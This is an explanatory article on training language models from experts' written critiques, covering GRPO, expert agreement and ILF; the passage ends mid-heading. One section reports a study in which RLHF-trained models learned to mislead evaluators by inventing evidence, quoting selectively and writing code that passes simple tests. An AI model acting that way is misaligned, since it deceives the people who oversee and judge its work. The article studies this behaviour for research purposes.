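# Training Language Models on Experts' Written Feedback Where Answers Are Hard to Verify

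## Why some tasks need an expert's judgement, and how models are trained on it

Training on written expert feedback is a family of methods for improving a language model, a program that produces text, at tasks where no other program can tell a good answer from a bad one. Much of the recent progress of language models in mathematics and programming came from training with automatic marking, but short stories and research plans can't be marked this way. Instead, an expert reads some of the model's answers and writes a critique of each, explaining what is good and bad in it. The critiques are then used to train the model.

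### What an answer key can and cannot do

A competition maths problem has one final answer, so a short program can compare the model's answer with the correct one and return 1 or 0. It can do this millions of times with very little computing power. Software tests can score code in the same way. Researchers call training on these scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Some tasks are hard to verify, meaning that no program or answer key can reliably mark their answers right or wrong. A request for a thousand-word story about a lighthouse, for example, has no single correct answer to compare a story with. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) explains that open-ended requests have many valid answers, and that an answer may satisfy one part of the request while failing another. A story can have fine sentences and a weak ending, and a single pass or fail mark loses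 that difference. Research plans can in principle be tested by carrying them out, but that is usually far too slow. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), which describes models trained to write research plans, relied instead on experts' preferences between plans, and acknowledged that comparing two individual plans can be quite subjective.

Training a model on problems with checkable answers can also improve its conversation, but in one study the gain was less than half of that from training on conversation itself. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, holding the training algorithm and the number of prompts fixed while varying the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. Its conversational test, AlpacaEval 2, counts how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference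 answer. Training on maths problems with an answer key raised that figure from 4.3% to 29.9%, while training on conversation with a learned reward raised it to 61.2%. The two models scored about the same on a standard maths test (79.8% and 79.2%). A model trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts still reached only 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2. The judge in these tests was itself a language model, which weakens the evidence somewhat, although on a second test the gap remained after a correction for length and formatting.

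### Too hard to judge, or too many to judge

Human supervision can fall short for two different reasons. One is that sometimes nobody can judge the answer. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of code so complicated that no reviewer could reliably tell whether it is safe to run. Proposals for that situation try to make people better judges, for instance by having them watch two models argue opposite sides.

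In other cases an expert could judge any one answer well enough, but training produces answers far faster than the expert can read them. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable Oversight as a Quantitative Rather Than Qualitative Problem*, argues that this is the more central case. A project has only so much human labour available per answer, and that amount determines which faults reviewers will catch. Shlegeris grants that the distinction becomes less clear in extreme cases, since some outputs, though not most, would take more than the project's whole budget to check.

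Training on written critiques applies to tasks with too many possible answers, and it assumes that good judgement exists but is scarce. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained models directly on an expert's scores for stories and research plans, and each run took on the order of 100,000 scored answers. If a human editor needed ten minutes per story, scoring that many would take roughly 16,700 hours, or eight years of full-time reading.

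### Reinforcement learning, step by step

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. Its weights, typically billions of numbers, determine those probabilities, and training means changing the weights. The model in training is the policy. One step of reinforcement learning then goes like this:

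1. The training program gives the policy a prompt, such as "Write a short story about a lighthouse".
2. The policy produces several answers, or rollouts. They differ because the draws are random.
3. An answer key, an expert or another model gives each rollout a number, its reward.
4. The program subtracts the average reward for that prompt from each rollout's reward. The result is the rollout's advantage.
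5. The program adjusts the weights so that rollouts with positive advantages become more probable and those with negative advantages less so.

The next step starts with new prompts and the slightly altered policy.

Suppose the policy writes four stories and the expert scores them 60, 70, 80 and 50. The average is 65.

| Story | Reward | Advantage | Advantage divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
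| A | 60 | −5 | −0.45 |
| B | 70 | +5 | +0.45 |
| C | 80 | +15 | +1.34 |
| D | 50 | −15 | −1.34 |

In symbols, for a prompt x with rollouts y₁ to yₙ and advantages A₁ to Aₙ, the simplest version of the update is

change in weights ∝ A₁ ∇log π(y₁|x) + … + Aₙ ∇log π(yₙ|x)

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to rollout y, and ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in which the weights must move to raise that probability fastest. Story C therefore pulls on the weights three times as hard as story B, and story D pushes them away with the same force. Practical versions add limits on how far one update can move the policy and a penalty for straying too far from an earlier copy of it.

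Only the differences between scores within a group affect training. An expert who marked every story 20 points lower would produce the same advantages, and if all four stories received the same score, the policy would learn nothing from them. Every token in a story also receives the same advantage, so when a brilliant opening earns a story a high score, training makes its dull ending more probable too. The expert may have known which part was dull but couldn't convey that in a single score.

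Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced this way of comparing rollouts with their own group in *DeepSeekMath* and named it Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The earlier standard method trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In their maths experiments, each group held 64 answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with many more samples per prompt than earlier methods, because an answer's advantage is measured entirely against the other answers in its group.

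The last column of the table shows a further step in original GRPO, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, about 11.2 here. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe that quantity as a measure of how much the sampled answers disagree. When the scores are close, dividing by it magnifies small differences. If the four stories had scored 64, 65, 65 and 66, the best would have beaten the average by only one point, but its advantage after division would be 1.41, more than story C earned with a lead of fifteen. A one-point lead in an expert's scores may well be noise. In Ye and Benton's story experiments, the expert, itself a language model, varied by four or five points when it marked the same work again. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a later variant, Dr. GRPO, which drops the division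 and keeps the plain differences from the average, −5, +5, +15 and −15.

### Imitation, preferences and the timing of feedback

Supervised fine-tuning is simpler than reinforcement learning. The training program shows the model a prompt and a finished text, and raises the probability of each token in that text. Shao and colleagues describe both methods with one formula. In supervised fine-tuning, every text has a weight of one, so the update never pushes the model away from a text. The method therefore needs good texts to imitate, while reinforcement learning needs only someone who can judge which of the model's own attempts are better.

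Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or probabilities of another, the teacher. If the student is trained on the teacher's finished texts, this is supervised fine-tuning on model-written text. If it is trained to match the teacher's probabilities, it learns more from each example, because the probabilities also show which other words were likely at each point. A model can be its own teacher if the teaching copy has extra information in its prompt.

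For tasks without an answer key, the usual source of reward has been human preference. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a model learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. The standard assumption, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace through current practice, is the Bradley–Terry model:

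probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that scores one point higher than another has about a 73% chance of being preferred. Once trained, this scalar reward model, which outputs a score and no reasoning, can score every rollout in a run. It is the simplest kind of judge model, a language model that scores rollouts in the expert's place. Other judge models write out their reasoning before they score, and may follow a rubric, a written list of criteria and weights. Wang and colleagues stress that all such substitutes lose information. Very different answers, such as a sound argument and a fabricated one, can get the same score.

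The timing of feedback also matters. Experts give offline feedback once, before training, on answers from the starting model. They give online feedback during training, on answers from the current model. Shao and colleagues compared two versions of a simple method that keeps correct maths answers and fine-tunes on them. One version drew its answers from the starting model throughout, and the other drew them from the current model. They performed alike early on, but the online version did clearly better later, when the current model's answers no longer resembled the old ones. Maths answers can be checked without an expert, though. Online feedback from a human expert requires that person to be available during training, and Shlegeris points out that online training suffers when judgements arrive late.

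### Letting a strong model play the expert

To measure how well a method uses scarce feedback, researchers have to compare it with unlimited feedback, which no human expert can supply. They often use a strong language model as the expert instead, and a weaker one as the policy. In Ye and Benton's story experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 judged the work of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. The stand-in expert can score every rollout, so researchers can measure what full supervision would achieve and how close a method that uses less feedback comes to it.

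Such designs are called sandwiching, a term whose meaning has shifted. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the original version, in which a model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only assess the result at the end. For example, laypeople might try to get sound medical advice from a model that has learned from both good and debunked research. In a first trial, with exam-style questions and an answer key in place of the experts, people who could chat with an unreliable assistant beat the assistant alone by about ten percentage points, and their own unaided scores by up to 36. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses the term in its original sense, with non-experts directing a model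 that develops software.

Ye and Benton's expert, by contrast, takes part throughout, because the methods depend on its critiques. Success in their version means that a little expert judgement can achieve a lot, but it doesn't show whether the methods could work without experts.

Using a model in a person's place has drawbacks. Burns and colleagues also did this, but in the weaker role, with small models labelling examples for large ones. They valued the speed of working without human participants but warned that a model may make different kinds of mistakes from a person. Ye and Benton acknowledge that their expert simplifies real expert preferences, even though its feedback varies. In their research-plan experiments, the expert and policy both came from Anthropic, and shared training may have made this expert's taste easier to learn than a human scientist's would be.

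### Performance gap recovered

To compare methods, these studies report the performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between the starting model and the best achievable model that a method covers:

performance gap recovered = (method − start) / (ceiling − start)

If the starting policy scores 40, the best achievable policy scores 80, and a method produces a policy that scores 72, the method has recovered (72 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 32/40, or 80%, of the possible improvement. The percentage is negative if the trained policy scores lower than the starting policy.

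The percentage depends on the scores chosen as its two end points. Burns and colleagues, who introduced the measure, used the weak supervisor's score as the floor rather than an untrained policy's, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) does the same. If a weak supervisor in the example above scored 60, the same result of 72 would count as 60% recovered instead of 80%, so percentages calculated from the two kinds of floor are not comparable. By this stricter measure, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 labelled examples for GPT-4, and nearly 80% after they adjusted the training to favour confident predictions.

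Setting the ceiling also takes some judgement. Ye and Benton set theirs by training directly on the expert's scores, and stopped those runs by hand once the policy's answers started to become all alike. The resulting gap was 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans, so recovering half of it means a gain of nearly 20 points for stories and nine for research plans.

### Two routes from critique to weights

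A critique can reach the policy's weights directly or through a judge model.

The direct route uses critiques to train the policy without scoring its rollouts. A model can revise the answer using the critique, and supervised fine-tuning then teaches the policy to produce the better version on the first attempt. Alternatively, the policy can learn from the critique itself, either by predicting its words or by matching the probabilities the policy would produce with the critique in its prompt.

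On the other route, the critique goes to a judge model, either as text in its instructions or as examples for fine-tuning it. The judge then scores every rollout, and reinforcement learning proceeds as with the four stories. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) orders training methods by how far they compress verbal feedback, from those that keep whole critiques to those that reduce a judgement to one number. The judge route is hard to place on that scale, because the judge learns from the full text while the policy receives only a score. One critique can influence the scores of thousands of rollouts that the expert never reads, whereas on the direct route it mostly applies to the answer it was written about. However, the judge route risks over-optimisation, where the judge's score keeps rising while the expert's falls.

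## What experts write, and how far it can be relied on

Whatever the training method, a policy can learn from a critique only what the expert put into it. What the expert puts in depends on how they record their judgement and whether that judgement is sound.

### Five ways to record a judgement

An expert can score an answer, compare it with another answer, write a critique of it, edit it, or mark it against criteria written in advance. The table shows all five for one real answer from *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset collected for the chip company NVIDIA. A user had typed only "Tourism marriage", and the model replied with a definition of destination weddings, eight numbered points about them and a list of popular places. The score, critique and edit come from the dataset, but the preference and the criterion are invented to complete the table.

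| Form | What the expert records |
|---|---|
| Score | "Mostly helpful", the fourth of five grades |
| Preference | Slightly better than another model's answer |
| Critique | Defines the term, explains its main aspects and names destinations, but some content is generic. The separate point about "unique experiences" is unnecessary. |
| Edit | The same answer without the point about unique experiences |
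| Criterion | "Every point gives specific information": not met |

The score and the preference show that the answer is fairly good but not how to improve it. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) had only preferences from professional screenwriters, covering more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations. They wanted to train a judge model that explains its verdicts, so they asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the missing reasons. They kept an explanation only if Gemini chose the same story as the screenwriters in both presentation orders, which left about 1,400 pairs. Those explanations fit the verdicts, but the screenwriters may have had different reasons.

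Asking people for their reasons when they make a judgment avoids this guesswork. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had people compare two answers on a six-step scale, from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better", and justify the choice in 10 to 50 words. A HelpSteer3 critique of a single answer is longer, at 50 to 250 words, and can cover several faults.

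An edit shows exactly what the expert would change, but the expert has to rewrite the answer as well as read it. For *Beemo* (2024), a collection of machine-written texts with expert corrections, 25 experienced editors earned about $20 an hour to check facts and improve style. *Beemo* recommends changing between 20% and 40% of each text, and editors could skip texts that needed no changes or too many. HelpSteer3 also left out the best and worst answers, so edits mostly cover answers of middling quality. Edits also don't explain why the expert made a change. Someone who saw only the edited wedding answer couldn't tell whether the deleted point was false, dull or too long.

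Criteria take effort to write, but an expert can then apply them to any number of answers. However, they cover only the faults their author foresaw, and marking answers against them still takes time. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical models, physicians made up to 30 separate decisions about each answer.

### What makes a critique useful

Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, looked for three qualities in feedback on a story. The feedback should address the story's most serious problem, be specific to that story, and suggest changes that would improve it. They found that suggesting such changes did most to make feedback constructive.

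They also give an example of weak feedback, which a language model wrote about a five-sentence story. In the story, a couple find a stray dog, advertise for its owner without success, and keep it. The model made a petty suggestion to reword a sentence that was already clear. It also wrongly complained that the couple had no reason to advertise if they were going to keep the dog, when they kept it only because the advertisement had failed.

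Human critiques can also be of little use. Three people reviewed the wedding answer. One praised the model for making sense of a vague request and suggested nothing, another called the answer perfectly helpful, and the third found something to change. When Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained a model to imitate such critiques, many of its critiques also described an answer's quality without saying how to improve it. An editing model normally received three critiques, and only about two of them contained a usable suggestion.

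### How NVIDIA collected a quarter of a million critiques

More than 7,000 people in over 80 countries, hired through the contractors Scale AI and Translated, wrote the HelpSteer3 critiques. Those who judged science or code needed relevant qualifications, such as a degree or experience in software engineering. The requirements were lower for general requests, which account for 46% of the answers, so not all the critics were experts in the sense used here. Critics could check facts online but were not allowed to use language models. Each person reviewed two answers to the same request and could revise both critiques before submitting them, which discouraged harshness over minor faults.

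Three to five people reviewed each answer. The researchers kept the three critiques whose grades were closest together, and dropped the answer if even those were far apart, for example if one critic found it perfectly helpful and another only slightly helpful. That left about 245,000 critiques, three for each of 81,642 answers, with an average length of 438 characters (roughly 70 words). The researchers had inspected early samples and concluded that a lone dissenter was usually mistaken. But a lone dissenter is sometimes the only person who noticed a fault, and filtering by grade removes that critique too.

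Other people then edited 14,461 of the answers. At first, many editors ignored the critiques and made whatever changes they thought were needed. One editor of the wedding answer also cut a point about the local economy and added advice about marrying legally at home first. The researchers looked into such disagreements and found that the critics were right much more often than the editors. They suspect that the incentives differed, because an editor who acknowledges a serious fault in an answer has to fix it, while a critic only has to point it out.

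### How far experts agree

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two people always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports 0.89 on a version that penalises large disagreements more heavily. However, the researchers calculated this after removing outlying judgements and the samples on which people still disagreed strongly, and they say this filtering is one reason the figure is high. They removed those samples partly because strong disagreement suggested that a task was too subjective. Stories and research plans are subjective tasks, so the figure is weak evidence of how much experts would agree on them.

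Physicians agree much less. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, physicians decided whether a model's answer met a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. The observed agreement of 77.5% therefore corresponds to a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.36.

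Differences in how strict individual physicians were explain little of this disagreement, since the physician's identity accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in marks. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases where the request was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13% both where nothing was uncertain and where medicine itself had no clear answer. They tended to agree about clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones, though this partly reflects how the study measured quality. *ClinConsensus* found similar trouble with answers that were broadly plausible but didn't specify when to seek emergency care or when a medicine was unsafe.

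Even so, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained. Some of it may arise because the same physician would judge a case differently at different times. No HealthBench physician judged the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who were shown a difficult type of breast biopsy a second time gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

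Professional writers agree moderately when judging fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 writers trained at leading American writing programmes compared pairs of short passages in the style of well-known authors. A human writer had written one passage in each pair and an AI model the other, and the judges didn't know which was which. Some models were prompted with instructions and examples, and others were fine-tuned on the author's books. Another 516 college-educated readers made the same comparisons. The table gives the agreement (kappa) within each group.

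| Judges | Quality, prompted AI | Quality, fine-tuned AI | Style, prompted AI | Style, fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| General readers | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Other studies of experienced judges give similar results. *A Confederacy of Models* (2023) reports a weighted kappa of 0.48 between assessors scoring stories. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), professional writers ranked versions of a paragraph with a Kendall's W of 0.505, on a scale of agreement from 0 to 1. With this much agreement, a model can still learn something from expert taste, but one writer's critique doesn't reliably predict what other writers would think.

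The choice of judges can reverse the result. When the AI models worked from a prompt, the trained writers preferred the human passages on quality by roughly eight to one. The general readers hardly agreed with one another, but as a group they chose the AI passage in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model.

### Knowledge that experts can't put into words

Experts may also be unable to explain a judgement they make easily. In June 2026 the investment firm Bridgewater and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of six routine tasks, such as deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investor. Investors considered these tasks trivial but got stuck when they tried to explain their decisions. They counted an article about new tariffs on China as relevant to American markets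 and one about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland as irrelevant, although both combined politics with finance.

The researchers first tried to put the investors' knowledge into instructions. With a prompt that only stated each task, five leading models matched the investors' labels about 48% of the time on average. With instructions that experts had written, the models scored between 74% and 78%. Some of the improvement came from redefining the tasks. For instance, experts suggested sorting articles into three groups instead of two, so that a small company's share offering could count as relevant but uninteresting. Refining the prompts automatically brought no further improvement, and all five models stayed below the 80% that investors wanted.

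Bridgewater next trained a model on labelled examples. The first labels came from non-experts, and many were wrong. Having experts relabel everything would have been expensive, so the team trained a model on the non-experts' labels and tested it on the same examples. If the model's answer differed from the label, either the example was hard or the label was wrong, and an expert decided which. After training on the corrected labels, an open model, Qwen3-235B, scored 84.7% on separate test examples. The best prompted model had scored 78.2%, so the trained one made about 30% fewer mistakes.

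This procedure saves expert time, but it can miss mistakes that the non-experts made consistently, because the model learns to repeat them and no conflict appears. The study also doesn't report how often the investors agreed with one another, so it is hard to know how much improvement above 84.7% is possible. The 6.5-point gain is also an inexact measure of unspoken knowledge, because the trained and prompted models were different and the team refined its training method over several rounds. Still, the examples seem to have conveyed something that the instructions didn't. Critiques are limited in the same way as instructions, and an expert who has to give a reason may give one that sounds right but had little effect on the decision.

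Language models often reach the right verdict for poor reasons, which matters when a model is used in place of the expert. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models compare pairs of HelpSteer3 answers and checked their critiques against the human ones. The rate of correct choices with flawed critiques was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both models from 2025. These rates may be somewhat too high, because the test could count a sound criticism as flawed if the human critic hadn't made it. In one case, a judge model correctly preferred the first of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution, but said that both were accurate and the first was better organised. The human critic had found historical errors in the second. With only two options, a judge can guess correctly half the time. Wang, Wang and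 colleagues respond by rewarding judge models for matching the main points of human critiques.

### Polished answers can mislead evaluators

An expert has to notice an answer's faults to write a good critique, and training can make those faults harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained both with rewards that imitated human approval. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because people checking programs had mostly written a few simple tests of their own.

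Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program. Both tasks had known correct answers, so the researchers could count the evaluators' mistakes.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' errors before training | Evaluators' errors after training |
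|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, judgements on the same task | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The answers themselves were correct hardly more often than before. The question-answering model had learned to quote selectively, invent evidence and make consistent but false arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others. On one set of questions, evaluators did worse than chance.

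The experiment used models that are now far out of date, and evaluators had only three minutes for a passage of around 5,000 tokens. An expert with an hour would surely catch more. But the researchers could detect the effect only because these tasks had answer keys. Stories have no answer key, so the same check couldn't detect a policy that had learned to write stories that merely impressed its evaluators.

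Evidence from fiction is less direct. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained writers liked prompted passages less when detection software rated them more likely to be machine-written, partly because of the clichés. General readers didn't mind. A policy trained on general readers' preferences could therefore learn a style that professional writers reject, even though these readers, unlike Wen's evaluators, weren't making a factual mistake.

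### What averaging over experts can and can't fix

An expert's score can be treated as a sum:

score = quality + error shared by all the experts + the expert's personal taste + a random slip

Averaging several experts' scores reduces the last two terms. If these terms vary independently between experts, averaging four experts' scores halves the terms' typical size. Averaging therefore works well against tiredness, carelessness and unusual individual tastes.

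Averaging experts' scores works less well when the experts hold consistent but opposite views. Suppose one editor scores a spare story 80 and an ornate one 40, and another editor does the reverse. Both stories average 60, so the policy learns nothing from either editor's preference. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) treats this kind of disagreement as a normal part of judging creative work rather than as noise. One alternative is to train towards a single expert's taste.

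Critiques from several experts can be pooled, though not averaged like scores. Wang, Zeng and colleagues prefer three critics to one because people who give an answer similar grades often notice different faults. Pooling helps when each critic has overlooked something, but it also collects everyone's petty objections, so someone still has to decide which points matter.

When a request lacks context, additional experts also have to guess, so it is better to supply the missing information. More critiques would also not capture knowledge that none of the experts can put into words, but labelled examples might, as they seem to have done at Bridgewater.

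Averaging evaluators' judgements does not remove the errors they share, and voting can make those errors more common. Before training, 42.9% of judgements on these questions were wrong. If every question was equally hard, a majority vote of three independent evaluators would have been wrong about 39% of the time. After training, when 58.5% of judgements were wrong, the same vote would have been wrong about 63% of the time. More time per answer would probably help more than extra evaluators. The correct answers in that experiment also came from small groups of three to five people per question, but those people had no time limit.

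## Training on answers revised after a critique

A critique describes what is wrong with an answer, but supervised fine-tuning needs a good answer to train on. A model can produce one by rewriting the criticised answer with the critique in its prompt, and the policy is then trained on the rewritten answer. The training prompt leaves out the critique, so the policy learns to give the better answer on its first attempt.

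### Summaries from 100 critiques, then 5,000

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, tried this on short summaries of Reddit posts:

1. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, summarised 100 posts.
2. The researchers wrote a critique of each summary.
3. InstructGPT wrote 20 revisions of each summary, with the post, the summary and the critique in its prompt.
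4. A program chose the revision closest in meaning to the critique, since critiques often described what the summary ought to contain.
5. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a model of the same size, to produce the chosen revision from the post alone.

Evaluators preferred the new model's summaries to those written by the Reddit users 51% of the time. The figure was 44% for GPT-3 fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries and 35% for InstructGPT without further training. The test used only 100 posts, so each figure has a standard error of about five points, and the difference between 51% and 44% could be due to chance.

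A year later, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) described a larger experiment, with 5,000 critiques, in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. They named the method Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF). Annotators hired through Surge AI described the most important shortcoming of each summary, chose between two other summaries of the same post, and wrote an ideal one. The data and the human evaluations together cost $40,000, or about $8 per training post.

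| Model | Preferred to the annotators' own summaries |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following GPT-3, no further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on unrevised summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on the annotators' summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on revisions (ILF) | 31.3% |
| ILF, with a reward model choosing the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

The figure for ILF alone is well below the 51% of the first experiment, partly because the human summaries were better this time. Evaluators preferred them to the Reddit users' summaries 72% of the time. Crowdworkers, rather than the researchers, also wrote the critiques this time. With only 100 of these critiques, ILF did worse than the instruction-following model it was meant to improve on. The researchers suspect their own critiques were more useful because they often stated what the revision should include.

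Training on revisions did slightly better than training on the annotators' summaries, even though the annotators' summaries were better texts. The researchers attribute this to the revisions being easier for GPT-3 to imitate, since a model of the same family had written them. The lead is only 2.4 points, with a standard error of 1.7 on each figure, but revisions also did at least as well at smaller training set sizes.

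The last row of the table adds a second source of feedback, the annotators' choices between summaries. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries for each post. Using the reward model to pick among summaries from the instruction-following model also beat every form of fine-tuning, so preferences rather than critiques accounted for much of the final score.

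### How much the critiques added

The model could also improve its summaries without a critique. Scheurer and colleagues asked it to revise some summaries with a critique and others without one, then had people compare the revisions with the originals.

| Type of revision | Preferred to the original | Fixes the critique's main point |
|---|---|---|
| Without a critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| With a critique | 63.9% | 49.6% |
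| With a critique, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

If revision made no difference, the first column would show about 50%. Simply asking for a better summary therefore accounts for roughly half of the final improvement, while the critique and the choice among five revisions each account for about a quarter. The critique had a clearer effect on whether the revision fixed the fault the annotator had noticed, but even the best revisions fixed it only 57% of the time.

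To choose among the five revisions, the researchers asked the instruction-following model whether each one had incorporated the critique, and took the revision with the highest average probability of "yes" over five wordings of the question. People preferred this revision to a random one 56% of the time, but they preferred the longest revision to a random one 65% of the time. This comparison shows that the model was a weak judge of quality, though the researchers still used it because choosing by length suits only some tasks.

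### Revision as a way to reach a target distribution

ILF has a mathematical justification. Suppose that for each prompt x there is an ideal policy, which gives each answer y a probability that rises with its quality:

p*(y|x) ∝ exp(β R(x, y))

Here R is the answer's reward, and β controls how strongly the ideal policy favours the best answers. If two answers have rewards of 0.8 and 0.7, the better one is 2.7 times as probable when β is 10 and about 22,000 times as probable when β is 100.

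The aim is to bring the real policy π close to p*. The usual measure of distance between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p*, π) = Σ p*(y|x) log [p*(y|x) / π(y|x)]

Only π changes in training, so minimizing the divergence means maximizing Σ p*(y|x) log π(y|x), where the sum runs over all possible answers y. This is equivalent to supervised fine-tuning on answers drawn from the ideal policy p*.

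Nobody can draw answers from the ideal policy p*, but revisions made after an expert's critique should be closer to it than first attempts are. Importance sampling corrects for drawing from the wrong distribution by giving each revision y the weight p*(y|x)/q(y|x), where q(y|x) is the probability that the whole process of answering, criticising and revising produces y. The researchers couldn't calculate q, so they assumed it was about the same for every revision. They also let β grow without limit, which gives all the weight to the revision with the highest reward. These two simplifications reduce the method to the procedure they used, fine-tuning on the best revision of each answer.

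The derivation shows what the method is meant to approximate, but it doesn't guarantee a good policy. The reward was the model's own estimate of whether a revision had followed the critique, so a revision that followed bad advice would have scored well.

### Programs, where tests can choose the revision

In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) applied ILF to short Python exercises, which can be checked with unit tests. People wrote critiques only of programs that had failed their tests. For example, one program was supposed to add up every other number in a list but added up all of them, and the critic explained which numbers to select and how. A second model then rewrote the program, and the researchers kept the new version only if it passed the tests.

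CodeGen-Mono, the 6.1-billion-parameter model used as the policy, solved 26% of the test exercises at the first attempt before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the correct solutions supplied with the exercises lowered that to 22%, while ILF raised it to 36%. As with summaries, revised versions of a model's own answers were better training data than text from other sources.

An earlier report of the code experiment, *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023), found that critiques written by a language model led to far lower scores than human critiques. Revisions also became less reliable when a critique dealt with several bugs at once. Both findings come from models that are now very old. The experiment also used tests to remove every failed revision, including those based on poor critiques, and no such tests exist for stories or research plans.

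### Which models can follow a critique

Scheurer and colleagues restricted their summary experiments to the largest GPT-3 models because smaller ones couldn't follow simple corrections. They tested this by giving models a sentence containing up to ten offensive words and an instruction to remove up to three specific ones. The model with 175 billion weights produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the model with 6.7 billion and less than 2% for the two smallest. Chen and colleagues used a much smaller model and addressed this problem by first training a separate copy of it on human-written examples of programs repaired after a critique.

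By 2026, models with about eight billion weights could revise their own work well enough to learn from it, but the same critique doesn't help every model equally. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes training critics together with the model that revises, on creative writing and long research reports. A critic with eight billion weights led to better results than gpt-oss-120B, a much larger model without this training. Rewarding the critic for both good critiques and the good revisions they led to worked better than rewarding either alone. A human expert's critique may therefore be sound but still hard for a particular model to use.

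### Revising during reinforcement learning

ILF collects its critiques in rounds, and most of the experiments ran only one. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, moved revision into reinforcement learning, with online feedback from the critic. They call their method Self Distillation, because the policy acts as its own teacher when it has a critique in its prompt. (They also tested a second method, which trains the policy to predict the critic's words.)

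For each prompt x, the policy writes an answer y and the critic writes a critique of it. The policy then writes a revision y′ from a longer prompt x′, which contains x, y and the critique. In maths, the instructions tell the policy to write a fresh solution that mentions neither the critique nor the earlier attempt. Otherwise it would learn to refer to a critique that users never see.

Ordinary reinforcement learning could reward both attempts, but the policy might then learn to make good use of critiques without improving its first attempts. Self Distillation therefore adds an update that makes good revisions more probable in response to the original prompt. Its general objective is the average of

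[π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x′)] × A

where A is the revision's advantage. The fraction compares the probability of writing the revision without the critique with a reference probability. The method depends on how A and the reference are chosen.

### Why good critiques can stop the learning

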